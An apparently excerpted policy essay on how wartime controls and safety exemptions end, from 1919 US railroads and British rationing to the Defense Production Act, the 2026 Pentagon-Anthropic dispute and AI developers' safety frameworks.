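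William McAdoo, who had run the railroads for the government, had asked Congress for five more years, and the railroad unions wanted public ownership. But the owners wanted their property back, shippers resented a steep rise in freight rates, and the government was losing money, roughly a billion dollars in all. In May 1919 Wilson announced that he would return the lines at the end of the year, and he later gave Congress two more months to prepare. The Transportation Act, passed two days before the handover, gave the Interstate Commerce Commission new powers to set minimum rates and approve mergers, so regulation settled above its prewar level, as Higgs's theory predicts.

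Price control in the Second World War reached much further into daily life. Its leading historian, the economist Hugh Rockoff, concluded in *Drastic Measures* (1984) that temporary controls can sometimes do more good than harm. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, business wanted the controls gone. A letter from the Office of Price Administration (1945), which ran them, shows that the National Association of Manufacturers had called for all price and rent controls to end in February 1946. Many economists thought this too soon. In an article for Econlib, Rockoff says that more than fifty of them, including supporters of the free market, asked Congress in April 1946 to keep controls for another year, until supply had caught up with demand.

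The price control law was due to expire on June 30, 1946. Congress passed an extension so weak that President Truman vetoed it. A temporary extension required unanimous consent in the Senate, and Time reported that O'Daniel of Texas objected. The controls expired at midnight. Truman appealed to the public by radio, and by the White House's count the telegrams ran 50 to 1 in his favor, though people who had just heard the president ask for help were not a representative sample.

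Congress revived the controls in late July but exempted meat until August 20. Ranchers sold heavily before the ceilings returned. Livestock shipments then nearly stopped, and about two-thirds of New York butcher shops closed, according to Time's *Ceiling Zero*. Businesses ran advertisements telling people who wanted a roast of beef to support abolishing the price agency, the historian Meg Jacobs said on BackStory's *Where's the Beef?*. Democratic politicians begged for a suspension before the November election, but Truman at first refused. Time's *The Politics of Meat* quotes him calling it "wholly wrong" to blame the shortage on price control. He gave in and lifted the controls on meat on October 14. The Republicans won both houses of Congress on November 5, and four days later he ended nearly all the other ceilings.

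In *Statement by the President Upon Terminating Price and Wage Controls*, Truman (1946) blamed the end of controls on a bad law, lost public support and sellers who were holding back their goods. He said that as officials freed one product after another, sellers of the rest waited for their turn, and some deliberately kept goods off the market to force an end to controls. If a rancher can sell a steer for $200 under the ceiling or $260 without it, and feeding the animal until the next decision costs $10, waiting is profitable on average when the chance that the ceiling will be lifted is better than one in six. Each rancher who waits worsens the shortage, which makes it more likely that the ceiling will be lifted.

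*The 1946 Voter Revolt Against Government Regulation* (Anderson, 1991), an article in a free-market magazine, treats the 1946 election as a public rejection of controls. But strikes and a housing shortage also hurt the Democrats that year, and the rejection did not last. Congress authorized price controls again for the Korean War, under parts of the Defense Production Act that it dropped in 1953, and President Nixon froze prices in 1971. It is also unclear whether 1946 was the right time to end controls. Inflation jumped after the wartime ceilings ended, as the economists had feared, but did not jump in the same way after the Korean War controls, according to the White House's *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode* (2021).

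### British identity cards and rationing

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939, and people had to show them to the police on demand. The Labour government kept them after the war. According to the Journal of Liberal History's *Harry Willcock* (2014), the official reasons were that the cards helped to administer food rationing and that deserters still at large would supposedly be unable to get food without one. Aneurin Bevan, the minister of health, accepted the second reason but disliked the cards. Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK* quotes him telling the Commons in 1947 that people should be able to move about without a policeman asking them to prove who they were.

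On December 7, 1950, a constable named Muckle stopped Harry Willcock, a member of the Liberal Party, for speeding and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused. In court he argued that the emergency behind the act had passed. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no penalty, and he appealed. In June 1951 the judges ruled against him. According to a summary of *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, they did so because the government had declared the war over but had never issued the Order in Council (a formal order that ministers make in the monarch's name) needed to end the act. The presiding judge, Lord Goddard, nevertheless criticized the police, saying in remarks The Independent later quoted that using wartime laws in peacetime tended to turn law-abiding citizens into lawbreakers.

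Within a week, the London police had orders to demand cards only when absolutely necessary, such as when they suspected a serious crime or desertion, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1951). The law did not change. Willcock campaigned against the cards and tore up his own on the steps of the National Liberal Club, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *I am a Liberal and I am against this sort of thing*. Both the Liberals and the Conservatives promised to abolish them. The Conservatives won the election of October 1951 and ended the cards in February 1952, six and a half years after the war.

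The case probably mattered less than the change of government. Anthony Seldon, a historian of Churchill's last government, told The Independent that identity cards were simply dropped along with other wartime controls. The Adam Smith Institute's *The abolition of Identity Cards* reports that the health minister, Harry Crookshank, said it was "no longer necessary" for the public to carry them. Food rationing continued for another two years without the cards, which suggests that it had depended on them less than ministers had said.

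Britain ended rationing on July 4, 1954, when it stopped rationing meat, almost nine years after Japan's surrender. Rationing had become stricter just after the war. The government rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during the war. Britain was short of dollars to buy food abroad, so in this case the shortage outlasted the fighting. Ministers stopped rationing sweets in April 1949 but had to start again within four months because shops kept selling out. Shoppers resented rationing, and the Conservatives campaigned against it. Labour ended it for clothes in 1949 and petrol in 1950, and the Conservatives ended it for the remaining foods as supplies improved, so it is hard to separate the effect of the Conservatives' election victory from that of better harvests and more trade.

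### The bargain of 1915

Early in the First World War, the British army was short of shells, and union rules slowed the factories that made them. The rules limited overtime, night work and Sunday work, and reserved many machines for skilled men. On March 17, 1915, ministers met the leaders of most of the large unions at the Treasury. The unions agreed to relax their rules if the government made every war contractor promise that any departure from them would last only for the war. A law passed that July made the relaxation compulsory and required employers to record each departure.

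In 1919 Sir Robert Horne, the minister of labour, told the Commons that the government had records of between 30,000 and 40,000 departures from pre-war practices (Hansard, *Restoration of Pre-War Practices (No. 3)*). Three-quarters involved changes such as women working on machines that only men had used before. Horne's bill gave employers two months to restore the old rules. A local tribunal could impose a fine of £25 a day on an employer who refused. Factories that had opened during the war had to adopt the rules of similar older ones nearby.

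One member of Parliament asked why prewar customs that had never been law should now become law. Horne answered that the government had given its word and could compel employers only by statute. J. R. Clynes, a Labour member who had been a union delegate at the Treasury meeting, said that the unions did not trust employers to restore the rules voluntarily. Employers and unions had agreed on the text, which became law on August 15, 1919. Employers had to restore the rules by October, eleven months after the armistice.

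Most evidence suggests that the rules returned in engineering, where they mattered most. In the fullest study, *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (1989), Rubin cites the view of G. D. H. Cole, a writer on the labor movement, that the unions' wartime campaigning had persuaded employers to take the "line of least resistance". Rubin notes that historians disagree about why employers gave way. According to a history of the engineering firm Weir's, they wanted to avoid a fight with militant skilled workers.

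The courts played a small part. A 1924 study of industry on the Clyde, Glasgow's river, counted 25 complaints under the act. So few complaints could mean that employers obeyed, or that workers expected little from the tribunals. One engineering firm paid a £50 fine, the maximum for two days. When a union accused a Glasgow box maker of keeping women in men's jobs, the employer eventually won. After another ruling against the unions, the top official in the Ministry of Labour admitted privately that it was inconsistent with the government's promises.

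The act required employers to keep the restored rules for only a year, and employers soon challenged them again. In 1922, with unemployment high, engineering employers locked out the main engineers' union and won a dispute over managers' control of the workshop. Rubin links this dispute to the earlier quarrels over restoration.

Restoration also hurt people who had no part in the bargain. Clynes reminded the Commons that hundreds of thousands of women and less skilled men belonged to none of the unions that had negotiated it, and that many women now had to earn a living because of the war. The Spectator (1919) hoped that the unions would not insist on bringing back rules that had kept women out of many industries. Restoring a protective rule after several years may take something away from people who are poorer than those it protects. Restoring the interlocks would not have this effect.

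### The second promise

In 1942 Parliament made a similar promise to the unions. Employers were to restore the prewar rules within two months of the end of the war period and keep them for eighteen months. Unlike the 1919 act, which had itself set when employers' obligations began, the 1942 act left the minister of labour to decide when the war period ended.

In December 1946 the minister, George Isaacs, told the Commons that he would choose a day in December 1947 for the obligation to restore pre-war trade practices to begin (Hansard, 1946). By February 1948 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, was giving the date as December 31, 1948 (Hansard, 1948). The government kept postponing it every year, with the agreement of employers and unions. In 1950 Parliament removed the deadline, so that the obligation would begin only if ministers asked for an Order in Council. Lord Altrincham, who supported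 the bill for the Conservatives, said its real purpose was "to validate the non-restoration of pre-war trade practices" (Hansard, 1950).

No order was ever made, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Statute Law Revision* (1985), a report on obsolete laws, found that the promise had never taken effect. Neither the employers' confederation nor the Trades Union Congress objected to its repeal, and the *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1986* repealed it.

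Before the 1950 act, the old rules would have returned unless the government acted each year to stop them, but under the act they could return only if the government acted to bring them back. When one member asked Isaacs what would happen if the unions wanted the rules and employers did not, he promised only to consider it, according to Hansard (1950).

The unions had agreed to this, though, so it was not simply a broken promise. Isaacs told the Commons that neither side wanted to go back. He was defending his own bill, but the unions' support for it, and their silence when Parliament repealed the promise, suggest that he was right. Unions had made the rules mainly because they feared unemployment, and in 1950 there was very little. Many of the people who had taken skilled jobs during the war had also joined the unions, so demanding restoration would have meant asking employers to remove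 union members. Coate and Morris's theory concerns firms that invest in a policy, but here the unions, which the promise protected, had adapted too.

### Pressure to end controls and pressure to end exemptions

| Measure | Time from end of war to end of measure | Who wanted it gone | What forced the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government operation of railroads | 1 year 4 months | Owners and shippers | Wilson's announcement of a date |
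| US price ceilings | 1 year 3 months | Manufacturers, ranchers and, by late 1946, many shoppers | Shortages, then an election |
| British identity cards | 6 years 6 months | Liberals, Conservatives and some motorists | A change of government, after a test case |
| British rationing | 8 years 11 months | Shoppers and Conservatives | Better supplies and a change of government |
| Suspension of British union rules, First World War | 11 months | Skilled workers' unions | A written pledge and the threat of strikes |
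| Suspension of British union rules, Second World War | No legal end | Hardly anyone by 1950 | Nothing |

Each control in the first four rows burdened firms or voters who knew it was the cause and pressed to end it. With a safety exemption, the firm that gains is usually the better-organized side. These well-known cases show what can end a control but not how often controls end.

People under a control can also fight it in ways that people harmed by an exemption cannot. Ranchers could hold back their cattle, but the neighbors of a chemical plant have nothing to hold back. Willcock could get a court to examine the identity card law by refusing to obey it, but an exemption orders nobody to do anything, so nobody can disobey it. Mistakes also take longer to notice when the suspended rule guards against rare accidents. When ministers ended sweet rationing too early, they could see the mistake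 within months from the empty shelves.

Some emergency controls have lasted. Truman kept rent control when he ended the other price ceilings because, he said, tenants were in no position to resist extortionate demands. New York State later took over the federal controls, and a small number of apartments in New York City are still under them. Rockoff's explanation is that price controls almost always benefit some consumers, who then have a strong interest in lobbying to keep them. Sitting tenants, like people who benefit from an exemption, know exactly what they would lose, while people who cannot find an apartment because of the controls may not know the cause.

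Britain's wartime law on imports and exports lasted even though it had few voters to defend it. Like the identity card law, the 1939 act was to end when an Order in Council declared the emergency over. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found that governments had made no such order after the war and had used the act continuously for more than forty years. By 1985 the act was the main legal basis for controlling trade in arms and many other goods, so ending it would have required a new law to replace it. Parliament made it permanent in 1990. Traders had to get licenses, but ordinary people never had to show one to a policeman, and the act had no challenger like Harry Willcock, who refused to show his identity card.

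The suspension of union rules in the First World War is an exception to the pattern in the other direction, since it ended even though employers had gained from it. The workers who had lost the protection of these rules were as well organized as the firms. They had bargained before giving it up, and they had a written promise that the rules would be restored, a record of each departure from them, and the power to strike. At the American nuclear weapons plants, state governments eventually applied some of the organized pressure that unions had applied in Britain.

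The press operators' union could bargain in the same way before accepting the interlock waiver. It could ask the ministry to list every disconnected device, set a date by which the plants must reconnect them, and let a tribunal fine any plant that refused. The law would have to set the date, because a minister who can decide when the war is over can delay that decision for as long as the plants want the waiver.

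## The Defense Production Act, from the Korean War to AI

President Truman ended nearly all price ceilings in November 1946, but Congress gave him the power to impose them again in the Defense Production Act of September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. The act also let him seize property, decide which customers companies served first and restrict credit. These powers had expiry dates, and Congress let several of them lapse in less than three years but has renewed the rest ever since. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use one of the surviving powers against an AI company.

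### What the act lets a president do

The act began with seven titles, of which three remain.

| Title | Power | Who bore most of the burden | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders first and allocate materials | Suppliers' other customers | In force |
| II | Requisition property | Owners | Expired by 1953 |
| III | Lend, buy and subsidize to expand production | Taxpayers | In force |
| IV | Control prices and wages | Sellers and workers | Expired by 1953 |
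| V | Settle labor disputes | Unions and employers | Expired by 1953 |
| VI | Restrict consumer and housing credit | Borrowers and lenders | Expired by 1953 |
| VII | General provisions, including demands for information | Firms that must answer | In force |

Title I works mainly through priority ratings. Suppose a metalworking factory has promised parts to a tractor maker when the army orders shell casings. If the army's order carries a rating, the factory has to make the casings first, even if that delays the tractor parts. The president can also require a company to accept an order it does not want, and can allocate scarce materials between military and civilian buyers. Agencies issue priority ratings all the time, but they have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminum and copper, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and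 Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026).

Under Title III, the government pays companies to produce more. The president needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies to fix a shortage, but can waive that requirement during a national emergency or by finding that the shortage would severely harm national defense. Presidents have waived it with some regularity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title VII lets the government demand information from businesses, defines national defense, and sets the expiry date for most of the act.

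Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire. One bars wage and price controls, the act's most disputed power, unless Congress first approves them. Another protects companies from damages for obeying the act's orders, so a customer cannot recover damages from a factory that delayed its order because it had to fill a government order first. The other two cover voluntary agreements between companies and government reviews of foreign takeovers.

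President Eisenhower began lifting price and wage controls in February 1953, and by the end of June Congress had let the powers in Titles II, IV, V and VI expire. The armistice in Korea came on July 27, so these powers ended before the war did. When President Nixon froze prices in 1971, he relied on a law passed the year before, because the 1950 powers no longer existed.

### Fifty-three renewals and two lapses

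Congress has reauthorized parts of the act at least 53 times, or about once every seventeen months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A measure with a 95 percent chance at each renewal would have only a 7 percent chance of passing 53 in a row, so the act's chance at each renewal was probably much higher than 95 percent.

The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, and Congress revived it each time. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered all of the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush used other laws to prioritize military orders, which suggests that the army could do without the act for a while. The second lapse came in October and November 2025, during the government shutdown that also interrupted Medicare's telehealth payments.

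Congress renewed the act for five years in 2014 and then for six, but since the 2025 lapse it has granted only short extensions. The law that reopened the government in November 2025 moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill moved it to September 30. The date is now December 11, 2026, the same day that the cyber protections expire under the law described in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If Congress does nothing by then, the president will lose the power to issue new priority ratings under the act, make new Title III deals or demand information from firms, though the four permanent sections will remain.

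A short extension gives members of Congress time to negotiate changes, but it also makes the act's renewal depend on whatever dispute is holding up the next spending bill. As with telehealth, the act could lapse in 2025 without anyone opposing it. The lapse did not help the act's critics much, since Congress restored the act without settling any of their complaints.

### What counts as national defense

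The act's reach depends on its definition of national defense, which Congress has widened several times. In 1980 it declared energy a strategic and critical material. It added preparation for natural disasters in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in 2003. The definition now also covers homeland security, stockpiling and space. Presidents have used the act both to expand missile production and to speed up deliveries of baby formula.

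Critics on the right object to how far this has gone. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the act as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. But Congress itself wrote support for renewable energy into the act, as the legal scholar Dan Farber (2026) explains in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*

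That part of the text has not determined how presidents use the act. The Biden administration invoked Title III for clean energy technologies, over the objections of some members of Congress. In April 2026 President Trump declared natural gas pipelines, storage and export capacity essential to national defense and invoked Title III to expand them. In September he let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers without the other, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). In October he added petroleum, from exploration to refining, in a memorandum that named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Some of the act's funding went to a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production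 Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

The act still has military uses. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to rebuild weapon stocks that the war with Iran had depleted, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). But of the at least $13.1 billion Congress has provided for the act since the 2020 budget year, $10 billion was for the pandemic. The Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, including $6.8 billion for chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

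Each party has objected to some of the other's uses of the act, yet both have voted to keep it. Members who dislike the current president's use of it may expect their own party to use it after the next election. This would help explain why the act survives in a divided Congress, whether or not the industries it funds are powerful.

### The 2023 order on AI reporting

President Biden was the first to apply the act to AI safety. On October 30, 2023, he ordered developers to report to the government how they trained their most powerful models, how they protected the trained parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and relied on the power to collect information under Title VII of the act.

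The order left developers free to train and release what they liked, but many Republicans called it overreach. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule, so Trump did not have to repeal a regulation or ask Congress to act.

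Few people had a stake in defending this control. The companies it burdened were well organized, while the people it was meant to protect saw no immediate benefit from confidential reports. Even if Trump had kept the order, the government would have lost the power behind it when the act lapsed that October. The emergency statute let Biden quickly create an AI safeguard without Congress, but it also made the safeguard easy to remove.

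### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

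Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

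The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions gains some control over operations without answering to voters. Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable but no supplier would ever have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered exceptions that would require the Pentagon to call the company in real time, which could get people killed in combat.

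Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons because, it said, Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

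Any manufacturer might make the argument about reliability, since a company may know its machine's faults better than the buyer does. The Pentagon has more reason to object to the argument about surveillance, because it implies that current law permits too much, and in a democracy Congress normally decides that. But Anthropic was asking only that the government not use its product for this kind of surveillance, and the government could buy from others.

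At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### Could the act have forced Anthropic to comply?

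Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the threat before the deadline and concluded that the answer depended on what the Pentagon would order under Title I.

If the government had ordered Anthropic to provide the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could have argued that only the terms of sale had changed, and that the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could have answered that its limits were part of the service, and that it sold no version of Claude without them. This matters because the act does not clearly require a company to supply a product it does not already make. The regulations normally let a company refuse such an order, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and some agencies have read the power more broadly. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to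 win, but that the act's broad language on allocation arguably favored the government.

An order to retrain Claude to remove its safety training would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but courts have become skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous laws. In 2016 a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, but the government was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's choices in training a model count as speech, which is unsettled.

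Disobeying an order under the act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days. He added that the threat could change a company's behavior even if the Pentagon would lose in court. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write the rules for military AI instead. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

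### The ban and the court rulings

The Pentagon never issued the order. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He had threatened to treat Claude either as essential to the government or as so dangerous that the government must remove it. Rozenshtein and the California judge both noted that these positions were hard to reconcile.

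Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticizing the government, had denied it a chance to respond first, and had misused a 2010 law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

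The federal appeals court in Washington considered the designation under a different law, from 2018. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation, saying it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product is not a supply chain risk as the law defines one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

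The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and defense contracts. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the Washington court ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

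Posner and Vermeule would approve of the Washington judges' wartime deference. But a court that mostly accepts the military's judgment may not closely examine evidence like that in Lin's case. Officials said Anthropic was an urgent danger, but on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government was also soon discussing how to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos.

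The phase-out took longer than the Pentagon had planned. The original target was the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems, including one that sorts and analyzes intelligence. In September the Pentagon expected to move its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

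### The bill to reform the act

The main proposal to renew the act for longer is the DPA Modernization Act, or H.R. 7688. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. It would extend the act to September 30, 2031, and allow the president to use Title I only to address one of three situations:

- a national emergency that the president has declared
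- a natural disaster that the president has declared under disaster law
- a public health emergency that the health secretary has declared

At present the president only has to consider a priority order "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The new condition, that an order address a national emergency in force, would be a weak limit because nearly fifty emergencies are in force and a president can declare another without asking Congress. Under that condition, a president who wanted to use Title I during the 2026 war with Iran could have tried to rely on the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The courts might object if an order had too little to do with the emergency cited. A stronger limit would make Title I orders end unless Congress approved them, as Ackerman proposed for emergency powers.

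Other parts of the bill would give officials more freedom. Large purchases and subsidies would no longer need approval by an act of Congress, although the bill would also abolish the waivers that presidents use to avoid this requirement. It would raise the amount that can remain in the act's fund at the end of each year from $750 million to $2 billion, and add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense.

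The bill would bar aid to companies in which the president, certain officials or their close relatives hold at least 20 percent, and limit each subsidy to a year, with renewals of up to 180 days. It would also prohibit the government from using the act to acquire 15 percent or more of a company. That provision responds to a 2025 deal in which the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in a rare-earth mining company, a use the act does not clearly authorize.

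One clause would also create a new way to grant safety exemptions. It would let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies and minerals, or the permitting of facilities that produce them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define which regulations are relevant. If AI counted as a critical technology, a president might use the clause to set aside safety requirements in government purchasing. The clause would become part of a law that Congress has renewed for 76 years.

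### What the record implies for the three views

Higgs's theory fits the act's history fairly well. As the Korean War ended, the government gave up some powers but kept others that it had not had before the war, and it later applied those to energy, disasters and infrastructure. The growth is clear when measured by scope, as Higgs does, but spending figures alone would have missed much of it in the decades when presidents used the act mainly to give certain orders priority. The theory does not predict which powers Congress will drop, however, and the price controls that Higgs would have feared most were among the first to go.

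Those who see no general tendency can answer that the threats did not end in 1953. The Cold War continued after the Korean War, and a country that may have to fight has good reason to keep the power to put military orders first. They can also point to AI, since a new president abolished the reporting duty for it as soon as he took office. Tushnet's account best explains the changes between administrations. Biden and Trump used the same title of the Act to support competing sources of energy, and each called it national defense. Continuing danger does not explain as well why Congress kept the allocation power through decades when officials hardly used it.

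The act's history weakens the claim that expiry dates alone decide whether emergency powers last. All seven titles faced expiry in the 1950s, and only some survived. The lost powers burdened sellers, workers, borrowers and property owners, many of whom knew exactly which rules they disliked. By contrast, Title III pays its beneficiaries and spreads the cost among taxpayers, and a company that fills a priority order still gets paid. This supports the third view on who gains. Expiry dates still mattered in 1953, because opponents of price control did not have to pass a repeal, but since then Congress has often used renewals to widen the act.

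The dispute with Anthropic does not fit the definition of an emergency measure well. Hegseth's rule on lawful uses has no expiry date, and he presented it as the Pentagon's normal policy rather than a wartime exception. If the Defense Production Act lapses on December 11, the rule will remain, because it depends on the Pentagon's power to choose its contracts. The end of the war with Iran would not restore the limits either.

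## Who sets AI safeguards and who can relax them

Anthropic's two limits on military use were contract terms, so the Pentagon could press for their removal without changing any law. AI safeguards also come from developers' safety frameworks, from statutes, and from the rules governments set for their own agencies. These four sources differ in who can relax a safeguard, on what grounds, for how long, and whether the original rule returns afterward.

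### What developers promise when a rival is careless

The leading developers publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the protections a model with those abilities needs. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can change the text. Each framework has to address what happens if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections.

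In that case, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, lets the company lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- Lowering the safeguards does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI announces the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

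The third condition offers some protection, because two companies that both followed it could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Only a developer without such a rule could set the lowest standard. The first condition is weaker because it leaves "meaningfully" undefined. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster, and four other companies could each drop an expensive protection and add 0.05 percentage points to that chance. Each could say that it had raised the risk by only a twentieth, but together they would have raised it by a fifth.

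The clause has no end date and does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. If the rival's model is open-weight, copies will stay in circulation, so the reason for the lower standard might never go away.

Google DeepMind considers rivals' protections whenever it decides whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which has no special clause about rivals. If similar public models have few protections, the company reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also accept less security than it recommends if that level matches what others apply to similar models. It does not have to announce such a decision or keep stronger protections than its rivals. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the latest version is an improvement but still relies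 on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

Anthropic starts from the opposite position to OpenAI. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises certain protections whatever its rivals do, and presents stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay development for the sake of safety in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research:

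- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then match or exceed their protections.

The two approaches differ most when nobody knows how careful rivals are. OpenAI must confirm a rival's weakness before it can use its clause, so the stricter rule stays in force until then. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has the evidence, so it is free to continue in the meantime. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

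Anthropic puts more checks on a decision to go ahead than OpenAI does. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve the company's risk report. At OpenAI, a staff advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides.

### How the frameworks have changed

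Anthropic's loosening of its own safety rules is easy to trace in its change log. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had favored frequent tests over thorough ones. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its "ASL-3" security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from theft. Eight days after this change, it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

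The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. It gave neither war nor China as the reason, though its competitors include Chinese companies.

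The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has replaced hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. Anthropic has a point that a pause by one company achieves little if five others carry on. But the company that profits from continuing also judges whether the others are careless, and each of the others can use the same argument.

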